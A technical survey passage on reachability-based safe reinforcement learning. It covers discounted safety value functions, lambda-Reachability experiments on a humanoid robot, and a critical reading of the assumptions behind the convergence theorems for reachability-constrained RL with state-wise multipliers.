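Discounting makes the reward update a contraction, so the natural idea is to multiply $h(s_t)$ by $\gamma^t$ before taking the maximum. This works as intended for failures, since a crash counts for less the further off it is. For allowed states it does the reverse. A margin of $-10$ shrinks to $-10\gamma^t$, which rises towards zero, so a distant safe state looks worse than a near one. Akametalu and colleagues get round this by adding a constant $L$, at least as large as $h$ ever gets in magnitude, so that nothing is negative. They then discount and subtract $L$ again:

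$$V_\gamma(s)=\min_\pi\max_{t}\;\gamma^t\big(h(s_t)+L\big)-L$$

Fisac and colleagues proposed the form that most later work uses:

$$V_\gamma(s)=(1-\gamma)\,h(s)+\gamma\,\max\{\,h(s),\;\min_a V_\gamma(s')\,\}$$

One can read $\gamma$ as the probability that the episode continues. With probability $1-\gamma$, the episode ends now and the current $h$ is the final result. Otherwise, the undiscounted rule applies.

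The proof that this update contracts takes three steps. Apply it to two estimates $V_1$ and $V_2$ and subtract. The terms $(1-\gamma)h(s)$ cancel. Taking the minimum over actions can't widen the gap between the estimates beyond its largest value at any state, and neither can taking the maximum with the same number $h(s)$. The factor $\gamma$ in front remains, so

$$\lVert TV_1-TV_2\rVert\le\gamma\,\lVert V_1-V_2\rVert$$

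According to Ganai and colleagues, Fisac and colleagues used the resulting value as the critic in a standard policy-gradient algorithm, on tasks that included a lunar lander and a simulated running robot with 18 state variables. Critics of this kind are still in use. In *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026) train one on state-action pairs and prove the same contraction for any fixed policy. They identify the states with a safe value as the policy's safe set only in the limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

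### What the discount does to the set

That limit is necessary because at any smaller $\gamma$ the set is too large. Put the true value $V$ into the right-hand side of the discounted equation. The result is $(1-\gamma)h(s)+\gamma V(s)$, which is never more than $V(s)$, since $h$ now can't exceed the worst $h$ from now on. Further rounds can only lower it, so

$$h(s)\le V_\gamma(s)\le V(s)$$

The discounted value therefore correctly classifies every feasible state and every state where a failure has already happened. Its only errors are classifying states as feasible when failure is unavoidable, which is the worse kind of error for a safety method.

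The size of the error is easy to work out for a simple case. Suppose $h$ is $-1$ at every step until a certain crash, where it is $+1$, and the crash is $k$ steps away. At the crash itself the value is 1. One step earlier it is $-(1-\gamma)+\gamma=2\gamma-1$, and each further step back multiplies the distance from $-1$ by $\gamma$. This gives

$$V_\gamma=2\gamma^k-1$$

The true value is $+1$ at all of these states, but $V_\gamma$ falls to zero or below once $\gamma^k\le\tfrac12$. It therefore classes states as safe if they are at least 69 steps from the crash with $\gamma=0.99$, or at least 7 steps with $\gamma=0.9$. For a robot that acts 50 times a second, 69 steps take about 1.4 seconds.

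The scale of $h$ also affects how far ahead the critic can detect a crash. If $h$ is $-m$ before the crash and $+M$ at the crash, then $V_\gamma=(m+M)\gamma^k-m$. With $M=1$ and $m=5$, as when a vehicle is well clear of everything until a sudden collision, the critic fails to detect a crash only 19 steps away at $\gamma=0.99$. Rescaling the negative side of $h$ so that $m=0.1$ raises this to 239 steps without changing which states count as failures.

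Raising $\gamma$ also extends the horizon, but computation grows in proportion. At $\gamma=0.99$, cutting the error tenfold takes up to 230 rounds of updates. At $\gamma=0.999$, the crash goes undetected only from 693 or more steps away, but the same cut takes up to about 2,300 rounds. The usual compromise is to start training with a small $\gamma$ and raise it gradually. A designer can also add a safety margin, for instance by requiring $V_\gamma\le-0.9$ instead of $V_\gamma\le 0$. At $\gamma=0.99$, this detects the crash up to 298 steps ahead, but it also rejects states from which the agent would pass close to the limit without crossing it.

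### Keeping the sign right

The sign goes wrong because negative values of $h$ outweigh a distant positive one. Ganai and colleagues define $h$ so that it is never negative: it is zero at every allowed state and positive at failures. With this $h$, the simpler update

$$V(s)=\max\{\,h(s),\;\gamma\min_a V(s')\,\}$$

is also a contraction. A crash $k$ steps ahead now has the value $\gamma^k$, which is positive however large $k$ is, and a state that stays safe has the value zero. If $h$ takes only the values 0 and 1, this update and that of Fisac and colleagues are identical, as Ganai and colleagues point out.

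The feasible set is correct in exact arithmetic, but in practice a network's output must be accurate enough to separate $\gamma^k$ from zero. At $\gamma=0.99$, $\gamma^k$ is 0.5 at 69 steps, 0.05 at 298 and 0.00004 at 1,000. If the output is off by 0.05, a crash 300 steps away can't be distinguished from permanent safety. This form therefore needs a tolerance above zero, which reintroduces a horizon beyond which crashes are ignored. The critic also loses all information about margins, so a car that stops a centimetre from the wall has the same value as one that stops a kilometre away.

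El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, keep the signed $h$ and discount it directly, which Akametalu and colleagues had avoided. Their argument is that multiplying $h(s_t)$ by a positive number can't change its sign. The largest discounted $h$ along a trajectory is therefore positive exactly when the trajectory contains a failure, even though its size means little. They derive the method for reaching a target and note that the version for avoiding failure is analogous. In the sign convention used here, one update looks ahead over a short interval $\sigma$, during which the system passes through the states $s_r$:

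$$V(s)=\min_{a}\max\Big\{\max_{0\le r\le\sigma}e^{-\beta r}h(s_r),\;\;e^{-\beta\sigma}\,V(s_\sigma)\Big\}$$

where $\beta$ is the discount rate and $a$ now stands for the agent's choice of actions over the interval. The first term covers failures within the interval and the second everything later. The update contracts with factor $\gamma=e^{-\beta\sigma}$, and El-Hajj and colleagues prove that its only fixed point is the solution of a matching Hamilton-Jacobi inequality. The earlier discounted forms either contracted or kept the exact set, but had no proof of both.

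The drawback is the one that Akametalu and colleagues predicted. Along a trajectory that stays safe forever, the discounted margins rise towards zero, so with an unlimited horizon every safe state has a value of exactly zero. The boundary then separates this flat region from doomed states, whose values shrink towards zero the farther they are from the failure. This boundary is hard for a network to learn, for the same reason as before.

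El-Hajj and colleagues tested the method on two small systems. On the double integrator with a target to reach, the network's values closely matched a grid solution, but the target is reachable from everywhere, so there was no boundary to check. The second system was a car that drives at constant speed, controls only how sharply it turns, and must avoid a disc. In plots, the learned boundary lined up with the undiscounted reference. Both tests used a discount rate of 1 per second, which reduces the signal from a crash five seconds away to 0.7% of its original size. They computed the training targets from a known model by trying every action on a finite list, so the experiments don't yet show learning from recorded experience. They also leave open whether the iteration converges when a network approximates the value function, because fitting the network after each update may undo the contraction.

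### Looking several steps ahead

One-step updates have a second weakness, which no choice of discount removes. In each round, news of a failure travels back by one step. The critic learns about a fall 50 steps away only after 50 rounds, and every round in between relies on an estimate that is still wrong. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, deal with this by looking a random number of steps ahead along recorded trajectories. Their $\lambda$ sets the length of the look-ahead and has nothing to do with the Lagrange multiplier. For a recorded state $s_t$, the method works as follows:

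1. Draw a number of steps $n$, where $n=k$ has probability $(1-\lambda)\lambda^{k-1}$. The average is $1/(1-\lambda)$, which is 1 step at $\lambda=0$, 2 at $0.5$, 20 at $0.95$ and 100 at $0.99$.
2. Find the largest $h$ among the $n$ recorded states from $s_t$ to $s_{t+n-1}$.
3. With probability $\delta^n$, look up the critic's value for $s_{t+n}$ and keep it if it is larger. Otherwise ignore the critic, which Chen and colleagues implement by substituting $-10^6$ for its value. They call this *absorption*.
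4. Train the critic towards the result.

The recorded values of $h$ don't depend on the critic, so two different critics can produce different targets only through step 3. The contraction factor is therefore the average of $\delta^n$:

$$\kappa=\frac{(1-\lambda)\,\delta}{1-\lambda\delta}$$

With $\delta=0.99$, this factor is 0.99 at $\lambda=0$ and about 0.50 at $\lambda=0.99$. One round at $\lambda=0.99$ therefore roughly halves the error, while a one-step update ($\lambda=0$) guarantees a reduction of only 1%.

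Chen and colleagues stress that the method uses separate parameters to control stability and accuracy. In the discounted equation, $\gamma$ must stay below 1 for the update to contract, but it must also approach 1 for the solution to be accurate. In their method, $\delta<1$ ensures the contraction, and they prove that the solution approaches the policy's true safety value as $\lambda$ approaches 1, whatever the value of $\delta$.

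At any $\lambda$ below 1, some bias remains. For the certain crash $k$ steps away, with $h$ going from $-1$ to $+1$, solving the equation gives the value $2p_k-1$, where

$$p_k=\frac{(1-\lambda)\,\delta^{k+1}-(1-\delta)\,\lambda^{k+1}}{\delta-\lambda}\qquad(\lambda\neq\delta)$$

If both parameters equal $q$, this becomes $p_k=q^k\,(1+(1-q)k)$. At $q=0.99$, the critic classes a state as safe if the crash is at least 167 steps away, compared with 69 for the one-step form. At $\lambda=0$, the general formula reduces to $p_k=\delta^k$, which matches the equation of Fisac and colleagues with $\gamma=\delta$.

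Looking ahead along a recording uses the outcomes of the policy that produced it, so the method learns $V_h^\pi$ for that policy, not the value of the safest one. One-step updates that take a minimum over actions avoid this restriction. Chen and colleagues use the look-ahead method only to evaluate policies they have already trained.

### Tests on a humanoid robot

The experiments tested walking policies for the Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid robot, in three simulated tasks: flat ground, rough ground with slopes and stairs, and flat ground with balls flying at the robot. The critic received between 123 and 310 numbers per step, including joint angles and velocities and, on rough ground, a height map. The robot failed if its base sank to within 0.2 metres of the ground or tilted by more than 45 degrees or, in the third task, if a ball hit it. The balls weighed 50 grams and started two to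 five metres away, at three to six metres per second. At the start of each episode, a random disturbance pushed the robot towards failure so that the data contained enough falls.

For each task, Chen and colleagues recorded 2,048 simulated robots for 1,000 steps. They trained critics using $\lambda$-Reachability with four values of $\lambda$ and, as a baseline, the one-step discounted equation with $\gamma$ rising from 0.9 to 0.99. A third method used supervised learning to directly fit the largest $h$ from each step to the end of the recording. This method needs complete episodes, so they treat it as an ideal for comparison rather than a practical option. For the tests on the physical robot, they trained the critics in simulation, recorded data while pushing the robot or throwing balls at it, and applied the critics to those recordings.

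The main measure is the false-safe rate, here the share of states that the critic called safe although the robot went on to fail:

| Method | Flat, simulated | Rough, simulated | Balls, simulated | Flat, real robot | Balls, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda=0.99$ | 0.2% | 6.5% | 6.1% | 20.3% | 30.5% |
| $\lambda=0.95$ | 0.4% | 9.2% | 9.2% | 20.3% | 31.8% |
| $\lambda=0.5$ | 31.9% | 45.5% | 48.0% | 18.8% | 48.4% |
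| $\lambda=0$ | 47.4% | 60.2% | 59.6% | 31.8% | 54.0% |
| One-step discounted | 49.3% | 59.7% | 60.5% | 45.2% | 72.2% |
| Supervised | 0.1% | 2.7% | 2.1% | 19.9% | 23.2% |

Chen and colleagues also measured how early the warning came, as a share of the time between the start of the episode and the failure. In simulation, $\lambda=0.99$ gave 98% to 100% of that time as warning, and the one-step baseline gave about 22%. On the real robot, $\lambda=0.99$ gave 81% and the baseline 62% on flat ground, compared with 74% and 14% with balls.

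The average squared error of the value is less informative, because a critic can have a low average error and still get the sign wrong where the sign matters. The error was again lower with $\lambda=0.99$, at 0.09 against 1.04 on flat ground and 0.08 against 0.40 on rough ground. With balls in simulation, the errors were close, at 0.13 against 0.18, although the baseline missed ten times as many failures.

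On the real robot and flat ground, a look-ahead of two steps did slightly better than one of a hundred. Chen and colleagues suggest that noisy joint sensors make the robot's distant future hard to predict, while the balls are easier to predict because they fly along smooth paths and were tracked by a motion-capture system. They recommend matching the average look-ahead to the usual time to failure. Supervised learning roughly matched or beat $\lambda=0.99$ in every column. However, these experiments supplied the complete episodes that supervised learning needs, so they don't test learning from short fragments of experience, the main reason to prefer $\lambda$-Reachability.

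### Slow propagation or discounting

The one-step baseline may have failed because discounting gave distant falls too little weight, or because information about the falls had not yet propagated back to earlier states. Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to slow propagation, citing the run with $\lambda=0$, which failed almost as badly as the baseline. They describe that run as a one-step update without a discount, but they kept $\delta$ at 0.99, and by their own formula this gives the discounted equation with $\gamma=0.99$. The run therefore repeats the baseline, with small differences in training, and can't show which explanation is correct.

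Their other runs can, because they varied both $\lambda$ and $\delta$. The formula for $p_k$ gives how far ahead an inevitable crash would be detected under each setting if training ran to convergence, and $\kappa$ gives how fast training converges. The example suits this robot because $h$ is $-1$ when the G1 is upright and $+1$ when it lies flat.

| $\lambda$ | $\delta$ | Crash classed as safe from | Factor $\kappa$ | False-safe, flat | False-safe, balls |
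|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 69 steps | 0.99 | 47.4% | 59.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 70 steps | 0.98 | 31.9% | 48.0% |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 70 steps | 0.01 | 17.5% | 22.2% |
| 0.99 | 0.9 | 79 steps | 0.08 | 7.8% | 18.1% |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 90 steps | 0.83 | 0.4% | 9.2% |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 167 steps | 0.50 | 0.2% | 6.1% |

Swapping $\lambda$ and $\delta$ leaves $p_k$ unchanged, so the settings (0.5, 0.99) and (0.99, 0.5) would give the same result for this crash after unlimited training. They differ only in how fast they reach it. The faster setting had a false-safe rate 14 points lower on flat ground and 26 points lower with balls, so slow propagation raises the false-safe rate considerably.

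At $\lambda=0.99$ and $\delta=0.5$, the targets come almost entirely from recorded values of $h$, so slow propagation can have little effect. The false-safe rates of 17.5% and 22.2% at this setting are therefore a rough estimate of the errors caused by a horizon of about 70 steps alone. The one-step baseline has nearly the same horizon, but its rates were 49.3% and 60.5%. By this estimate, slow propagation accounts for roughly two-thirds of the baseline's failures and discounting for most of the rest. If anything, the estimate overstates the share of discounting, because Chen and colleagues cut the look-ahead off after 200 steps or at the end of the recording, which shortens the horizon at $\lambda=0.99$ below the figures in the table. They list only one random seed, so the exact split is unreliable.

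The share due to slow propagation also depends on the length of training, which was short in simulation. The critics trained for 2,000 steps, using estimates of $V(s')$ from a *target network*, a copy of the critic that changes slowly to keep training stable. The copy moved 5% of the way towards the current critic every ten training steps, which adds up to about ten full replacements. Unless the network generalized from one state to its neighbours, a fall could affect the values of states only up to about ten time steps before it. The simulated results therefore show that one-step learning is slow, and longer training might have closed part of the gap.

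For the real robot, training lasted 10,000 steps and the baseline still did badly, but that comparison is also flawed. The $\lambda$-Reachability critics were trained with additional terms, including one based directly on whether each recorded state had led to a failure, and the baseline had none. The published settings suggest that the run with $\lambda=0$ shared these terms. If so, they and the other differences in training explain why its false-safe rate was 13 points lower than the baseline's on flat ground and 18 points lower with balls, even though it had no longer look-ahead. Raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.99 lowered the rate by a further 12 points on flat ground and 23 with balls.

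## The reachability constraint in the training objective

A safety critic only labels states as safe or unsafe, so to train an agent that also performs its task, the training objective has to combine the safety value with the reward. Yu and colleagues do this in *reachability constrained reinforcement learning* (RCRL), which trains one policy to both pursue reward and avoid danger. Some earlier methods instead switched between a policy that pursues reward and a backup policy that only avoids danger.

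### Reward where safety is possible

Let $\rho_0$ be the probability distribution of starting states, and let $S_0$ contain every state in which an episode can start. The problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_0}\Big[V^{\pi}(s)\,\mathbf 1\{s\in S_f\}-V_h^{\pi}(s)\,\mathbf 1\{s\notin S_f\}\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_h^{\pi}(s)\le 0\ \text{ for every } s\in S_f\cap S_0$$

where $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition in the braces holds and 0 if it doesn't. From a starting state in the largest feasible set, the policy must earn as much reward as it can without ever failing. From any other start, failure is certain, so the objective ignores the reward and the policy only has to keep the worst violation small. The car that needs 25 metres to stop is an example. With 30 metres left, it can choose when and how hard to brake, as long as it stops in time. With 20 metres left, it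 should brake as hard as possible.

If episodes can start in every feasible state, the constraint applies to all of $S_f$. Yu and colleagues state as a proposition that any policy satisfying the constraint then has the largest feasible set as its own. In a deterministic system such a policy exists, because always taking the action with the lowest safety value keeps the agent inside $S_f$. The constraint doesn't require that action, so where several actions keep the agent inside the set, the policy can choose among them to maximize reward.

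Outside the feasible set, the objective minimizes the worst violation. Ganai and colleagues point out that this doesn't guarantee a return to the feasible set, since the agent can go on committing smaller violations forever. Suppose a robot starts 0.9 metres inside a forbidden zone and $h$ is its depth in the zone. Its safety value is 0.9 whether it leaves at once or stands still forever, so the objective doesn't favour leaving. A successor method called RESPO instead uses the total cost, which grows while the robot stays.

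### A multiplier for every state

A CMDP has one constraint and therefore one Lagrange multiplier, whereas RCRL has a constraint for every feasible starting state, so there are infinitely many in a continuous state space. RCRL handles them with a method from *Feasible Actor-Critic* (Ma, Guan and colleagues, 2021), which limited the expected discounted cost separately for each feasible starting state and gave each state its own multiplier, $\lambda(s)$.

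The size of this *state-wise multiplier* indicates how the state relates to the feasible set. The multiplier is zero where the best policy satisfies the constraint with a margin. It is positive and finite where the policy only just satisfies the constraint and the constraint prevents the agent from earning more reward. In an infeasible state, every policy violates the constraint, so each update raises the multiplier and it grows without limit. Ma and colleagues use the trained multipliers to map the feasible set. Because computed multipliers are always finite, they treat any value above a threshold as infinite. They estimate this threshold from the ratio of the average gradient sizes of reward and cost, and it was 2 in their navigation tests.

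A continuous space has infinitely many states, too many to store a multiplier for each in a table, so a neural network, the *multiplier network*, takes the state as input and outputs $\lambda(s)$. Its last layer applies the softplus function, $\ln(1+e^x)$, which keeps the output positive. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), a toolkit for testing safe reinforcement learning in autonomous driving, implements the network the same way.

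State-wise multipliers made a large difference when Ma and colleagues tested them on navigation tasks in Safety Gym. They called an episode dangerous if more than 10% of its steps were unsafe. When a Point robot had to press buttons, 3 of 100 test episodes were dangerous with the state-wise method, compared with 52 for TRPO (a predecessor of PPO) with a single multiplier, 66 for PPO with a single multiplier, and 73 for Constrained Policy Optimization. The two single-multiplier methods averaged 10.5% and 11.1% unsafe steps, close to the limit, but more than half their episodes exceeded it. When a car had to reach goals, the counts were 8 for the state-wise method and 47 to 77 for the others. The state-wise method also earned the least reward in both tasks. In the button task it earned 17.1, compared with 18.8 to 25.7 for the others.

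Ma and colleagues nevertheless claim to prove that, under certain convexity assumptions, replacing an average limit with state-wise limits never lowers the best achievable reward. They also prove that, if all starting states are feasible, every policy that meets the state-wise limits meets the average limit too. Restricting the choice of policies can't raise the maximum reward, so both theorems can hold only where the maximum is the same under both kinds of limit. Their method earned the most reward in three tasks where a robot had to walk or run under a speed limit. Better optimization could explain this result, since the state-wise limits can't raise the maximum.

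### Training without knowing the feasible set

With state-wise multipliers, the Lagrangian of the RCRL problem contains an integral of $\lambda(s)V_h^{\pi}(s)$ over $S_f\cap S_0$. The algorithm can't compute it, because $S_f$ is unknown until training has found it. Yu and colleagues therefore replace the Lagrangian with a *surrogate* that doesn't mention $S_f$:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{0\le\lambda(s)\le\lambda_{\max}}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_0}\big[-V^{\pi}(s)+\lambda(s)\,V_h^{\pi}(s)\big]$$

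The expectation replaces the integral, and the algorithm can estimate it from sampled states. *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) justifies this step by treating the expectation as the Lagrangian of a problem with rescaled constraints. Multiplying $V_h^{\pi}(s)\le 0$ by the probability of starting in $s$ does not change which policies satisfy the constraint, as long as that probability is positive, but it does change the size of the multipliers. A state that is ten times rarer among the samples needs a multiplier ten times larger to have the same influence on the policy.

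The surrogate has the same form for feasible and infeasible starting states, and the multipliers distinguish them. In feasible states, the multiplier should settle at a finite value. In infeasible states, it climbs to the cap $\lambda_{\max}$, and $\lambda_{\max}V_h^{\pi}(s)$ then outweighs the reward. Without a cap, the objective would diverge. Yu and colleagues prove, under an assumption discussed below, that the surrogate has the same solution as the original problem in the limit $\lambda_{\max}\to\infty$.

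With a finite cap $\lambda_{\max}$, an agent that is bound to violate the constraint may still accept a worse violation for more reward. If braking harder reduces the worst violation by 0.1 but lowers reward by 20 units, the agent brakes harder only if $\lambda_{\max}$ exceeds 200. The right cap therefore depends on the units of reward and of $h$. Yu and colleagues list no value for the cap among their settings.

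In a CMDP with a zero budget, a few initial states from which no policy can stay safe raise the single multiplier for all states. RCRL's state-wise multipliers also avoid this problem, because such a state raises only its own multiplier, at least if the network can distinguish it from nearby states.

### One training step

The version of the algorithm that the convergence theorem covers trains four networks: a reward critic $Q(s,a)$, a safety critic $Q_h(s,a)$, the policy $\pi(s)$ and the multiplier $\lambda(s)$. The two critics predict the reward value and the safety value if the agent takes action $a$ now and follows its policy afterwards. One step goes as follows:

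1. The agent acts. The algorithm records the state, action, reward, value of $h$ and next state $s'$.
2. The reward critic moves towards $r+\gamma\,Q(s',\pi(s'))$.
3. The safety critic moves towards $(1-\gamma)h(s)+\gamma\max\{h(s),\,Q_h(s',\pi(s'))\}$, the discounted update for the current policy.
4. The policy changes so as to lower $-Q(s,\pi(s))+\lambda(s)\,Q_h(s,\pi(s))$.
5. The multiplier network changes so as to raise the same quantity. Its gradient is $Q_h(s,\pi(s))\,\nabla\lambda(s)$, so $\lambda(s)$ rises where the safety critic predicts a failure and falls where it predicts safety.

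Suppose that in some state each extra m/s² of braking lowers the reward value by 2 and the safety value by 0.5. The policy update then favours harder braking only if $\lambda(s)$ is above 2/0.5 = 4. Because this cutoff is a ratio of slopes, the threshold for an "infinite" multiplier also depends on gradient sizes.

In steps 2 to 5, the algorithm samples states from its stored experience, not just from $\rho_0$, so it applies the constraint to every kind of state the agent has visited. This differs from the problem as stated, but it probably makes the agent safer, because the critic can miss a distant failure at the start of an episode and still detect it a few steps before it happens.

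The critics must learn fastest, the policy more slowly and the multiplier slowest. The policy can improve only if the critics are accurate for its current behaviour. The multiplier should respond to the best the policy can do under the current penalty, not to a passing mistake. Ganai and colleagues interpret the slow multiplier as a memory of which states were once feasible. If an earlier policy kept a state safe and a later one doesn't, $\lambda(s)$ rises again and pushes the policy back towards safety.

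### Why multiplier networks oscillate

The multiplier network is unreliable because all states share its weights. An update that raises $\lambda(s)$ in a dangerous state also changes it in similar safe states. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang et al., 2026) identifies two ways this worsens the oscillations of ordinary Lagrangian methods. The network over-penalizes safe regions next to hazards, and when the policy changes and visits different states, the network can lose the penalties it had learned for states that are still dangerous. Both problems add to the delay in any Lagrange multiplier's response to violations.

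The softplus output adds another delay. Its slope is $1-e^{-\lambda}$, so a multiplier of 0.0067 responds to the same signal about 130 times more slowly than a multiplier of 2. The penalty therefore rises slowly when a change in the policy makes a state dangerous after it has long been safe.

Ma and colleagues had already named oscillation as a remaining weakness. They updated the multiplier less often than the policy and delayed its training until the predicted cost came close to the limit. Zhang and colleagues make two larger changes. They add a quadratic penalty, which acts on a violation at once, without waiting for the multiplier to rise. They also stop following the gradient of the multiplier network. For each sampled state they compute the value that the multiplier should have after the update,

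$$\lambda_{\text{target}}(s)=\max\{\lambda(s)+w\,F^{\pi}(s),\,0\}$$

and fit the network to these targets by supervised learning. Here $w$ is the weight of the quadratic penalty and $F^{\pi}(s)$ measures how unsafe the policy is from $s$.

Zhang and colleagues compared this method with an older type of multiplier network on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five random seeds each. Its training curves oscillated less and ended with a better combination of reward and cost. In plots of the multipliers for a robot among obstacles, the older network marked almost the whole area as dangerous at high speed, while the new method still separated the obstacles and the braking distance around them from open space. These tests don't show whether the same changes would stabilize RCRL, because $F^{\pi}$ was a discounted count of violations with a tolerance of 0.1 rather than a reachability value. The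 critics may also cause instability. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) keeps the RCRL definitions of feasible states but warns that training the policy jointly with both value functions can be unstable.

### What the convergence theorem assumes

Yu and colleagues prove that, under four assumptions, the policy converges with probability one to a *locally optimal* solution of the RCRL problem, one that no small change to the policy improves. The proof relies on the critics learning fastest and the multiplier slowest. The policy and the multiplier hardly change while the critics learn, so the critics converge to the values of a fixed policy. The proof can then treat the critics as converged and the multiplier as fixed when analyzing the policy, which descends to a local minimum of the Lagrangian. The multiplier climbs to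 a local maximum, with the policy always at its best response. Yu and colleagues compare the assumptions with their implementation in an appendix.

The first assumption is that there are finitely many states and actions. The tasks have continuous ones, which Yu and colleagues chose not to discretize because doing so loses accuracy. The proof needs the assumption because the contraction property implies that the critics converge only if they can store a separate value for every state and action, which a neural network can't do. The assumption also fits poorly with the rest of the proof, which differentiates the critics with respect to the action and so requires a continuous range of actions.

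The second assumption is called strict feasibility. The term normally means that some policy satisfies every constraint with a margin, $V_h^{\pi}(s)<0$, but the published condition is only $V_h^{\pi}(s)\le 0$. The difference matters because a margin normally keeps the multipliers finite. A standard example is to maximize $x$ subject to $x^2\le 0$. The only solution is $x=0$, but the Lagrangian $-x+\lambda x^2$ has its minimum at $x=1/(2\lambda)$, which reaches zero only as $\lambda$ goes to infinity. In a continuous system, no policy has a margin at the boundary of the largest feasible set. The car travelling at 20 m/s exactly 25 metres from the wall has a safety value of 0 even under full braking. True strict feasibility therefore conflicts with the requirement that starting states cover the whole feasible set. At such a boundary state the multiplier may grow as large as in an infeasible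 one, so the multipliers distinguish feasible states from infeasible ones less clearly.

The third assumption requires the networks to be smooth, meaning that their gradients don't change too abruptly. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that it is still an open question whether neural networks in general meet this requirement. The proof also needs the weights to stay within a bounded set, and they rely on gradient clipping to ensure this. Clipping limits the size of each update but doesn't bound the weights, since many small updates in the same direction can still move them any distance.

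The fourth assumption concerns the learning rates. Each must add up to infinity over unlimited training while its squares have a finite sum, and the ratio of each slower rate to the next faster one must go to zero. In the experiments with a simulated quadrotor, the settings were:

| Network | First learning rate | Last learning rate | Interval between updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critics | 0.0001 | 0.000001 | 1 step |
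| Policy | 0.00002 | 0.000001 | 4 steps |
| Multiplier | 0.0000006 | 0.0000001 | 12 steps |

Yu and colleagues say they approximate the assumption by always giving the critics the highest learning rate and the multiplier the lowest. But by the end of training, the critics and the policy have the same rate. If update intervals are included, the critics go from 20 times faster than the policy to 4 times faster, and the policy goes from 100 times faster than the multiplier to 30 times faster. These gaps shrink, whereas the theorem requires them to grow without limit. In the Safety Gym experiments, the critics and the policy had the same learning rate throughout. Well-separated speeds may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't cover these settings.

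According to the appendix, the theorem applies to a deterministic policy, which may explore too little. In practice, the agent adds randomness to its actions during training and takes the mean action when tested. The safety critic therefore learns the value of a noisier policy than the one tested.

### What the theorem leaves open

Even if all four assumptions held, the theorem would not guarantee safety. The proof treats the limit of the safety critic as the policy's true safety value, but the discounted update converges to a lower value, which can fail to reflect a failure far in the future. The theorem therefore applies to a problem with a looser constraint than the one stated.

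A local optimum may also be unsafe. For example, a drone may be able to pass a pillar safely on the right but not on the left, where the gap is too narrow. If its policy goes left, small changes only shift the point of impact, and training can stop at the least damaging collision, with the multiplier at its cap. Yu and colleagues use a theorem to show that a local saddle point solves the constrained problem, but that theorem lets the multipliers grow without limit, and a multiplier stuck at its cap doesn't show that the policy is feasible. Zhang and colleagues prove that their method converges to a global optimum, but they assume that the average of two safe policies is also safe, which in effect makes the set of safe policies convex. This assumption can fail even when a drone can pass a pillar safely on either side, because averaging the two routes sends it into the pillar.

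To find the largest feasible set, training must also start episodes from every part of it. Since the set is unknown, Yu and colleagues suggest drawing starting states uniformly from the allowed states. This is easy in a simulator, but on a real car it would mean starting some episodes at full speed in front of a wall. Their quadrotor experiment didn't meet the condition, because episodes started with a horizontal position between $-1.5$ and 1.5 metres and a tilt of at most 0.2 radians. A quadrotor hovering at a horizontal position of 1.8 metres is equally safe, since the constraint only limits altitude, and one with a slightly larger tilt can probably recover. The missing positions hardly matter, because the dynamics are the same at every position, but the missing tilts might. About a third of the starting altitudes were outside the allowed band, so many episodes also began in states that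 already violated the constraint.

The proof that the surrogate is equivalent to the original problem contains a further gap. It splits the minimization over policies into one problem for feasible starts and another for infeasible starts, because the policy's actions in the two regions are independent. However, the values are not independent, since trajectories can pass from one region to the other. For example, a quadrotor that starts above the altitude limit can descend into the feasible set, and its reward then depends on what the policy does there.

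Both parts of the problem have a common solution under stronger conditions, namely that the starting states cover the feasible set, the cap goes to infinity and the policy can choose its action in each state separately. A policy that satisfies the constraint never leaves the feasible set once inside, so its value from a feasible start doesn't depend on its actions elsewhere. From an infeasible start, the worst violation happens before the agent enters the feasible set, because $h$ stays at or below 0 afterwards. Training meets none of the three conditions exactly. The cap is finite, one network produces all the actions, and early policies leave the feasible set. *Safe Score Matching* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) uses a similar split to train a policy, but presents it as a target for a single policy update with fixed critics, not as an exact decomposition of the whole problem.

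### The 2022 experiments

Yu and colleagues tested RCRL on three kinds of task and reported all outcomes as plots and learning curves, without a table of final rewards or violation rates.

On the double integrator, the plotted boundary of the learned feasible set nearly coincides with that of a grid solution. A controller that plans ahead with a barrier constraint found a smaller set, and one that plans ahead with a constraint on its final state came close to the grid solution, with some discretization error. This is the only experiment with a known correct answer, and the system has just two state variables.

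In the second task, the quadrotor follows a circle while keeping its altitude between 0.5 and 1.5 metres. The circle has a radius of 1 metre and its centre is 1 metre above the ground, so two-thirds of the track lies outside the allowed band and the agent has to give up accuracy to stay safe. The version of RCRL used for this task, Reachable Actor Critic (RAC), builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that learns from stored experience and encourages varied actions. The four baselines also used SAC: one with a single multiplier on expected cost, one with a fixed penalty in the reward, one with a control barrier function and one with a safety index.

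Averaged over five training runs, RAC reached zero violations and tracked the circle closely within the band. The single multiplier and the fixed penalty earned more reward but, like the safety index, violated the altitude limits. The barrier function was too conservative to track well. Each test used four fixed starts at rest, two in the middle of the band and two only 3 centimetres inside its limits, and hovering is safe from all four. The tests therefore show that RAC can earn reward while staying safe, but not whether it can recover from a fast or tilted start near the boundary of the feasible set.

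The third set of tasks came from Safety Gym, where robots had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards or pillars. The agent received 76 numbers per step in two tasks and 112 in the third, which used the four-legged Doggo robot and had 12-dimensional actions. Most of these numbers came from a simulated lidar, a sensor that measures distances to objects. The baselines were plain PPO and three constrained versions of it, one each with a single multiplier, a barrier function and a safety index. In the curves, RCRL has the lowest violation rates and a reward similar to or higher than that of the constrained baselines.

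For these tasks, the safety critic was trained on the largest $h$ recorded over the rest of each episode, without the discounted update. This avoids the bias from discounting, but the convergence theorem covers a different algorithm. The theory also assumes that the agent observes the full state. With lidar, two different situations can produce the same readings, and the critic must then give both the same value even if only one is safe.

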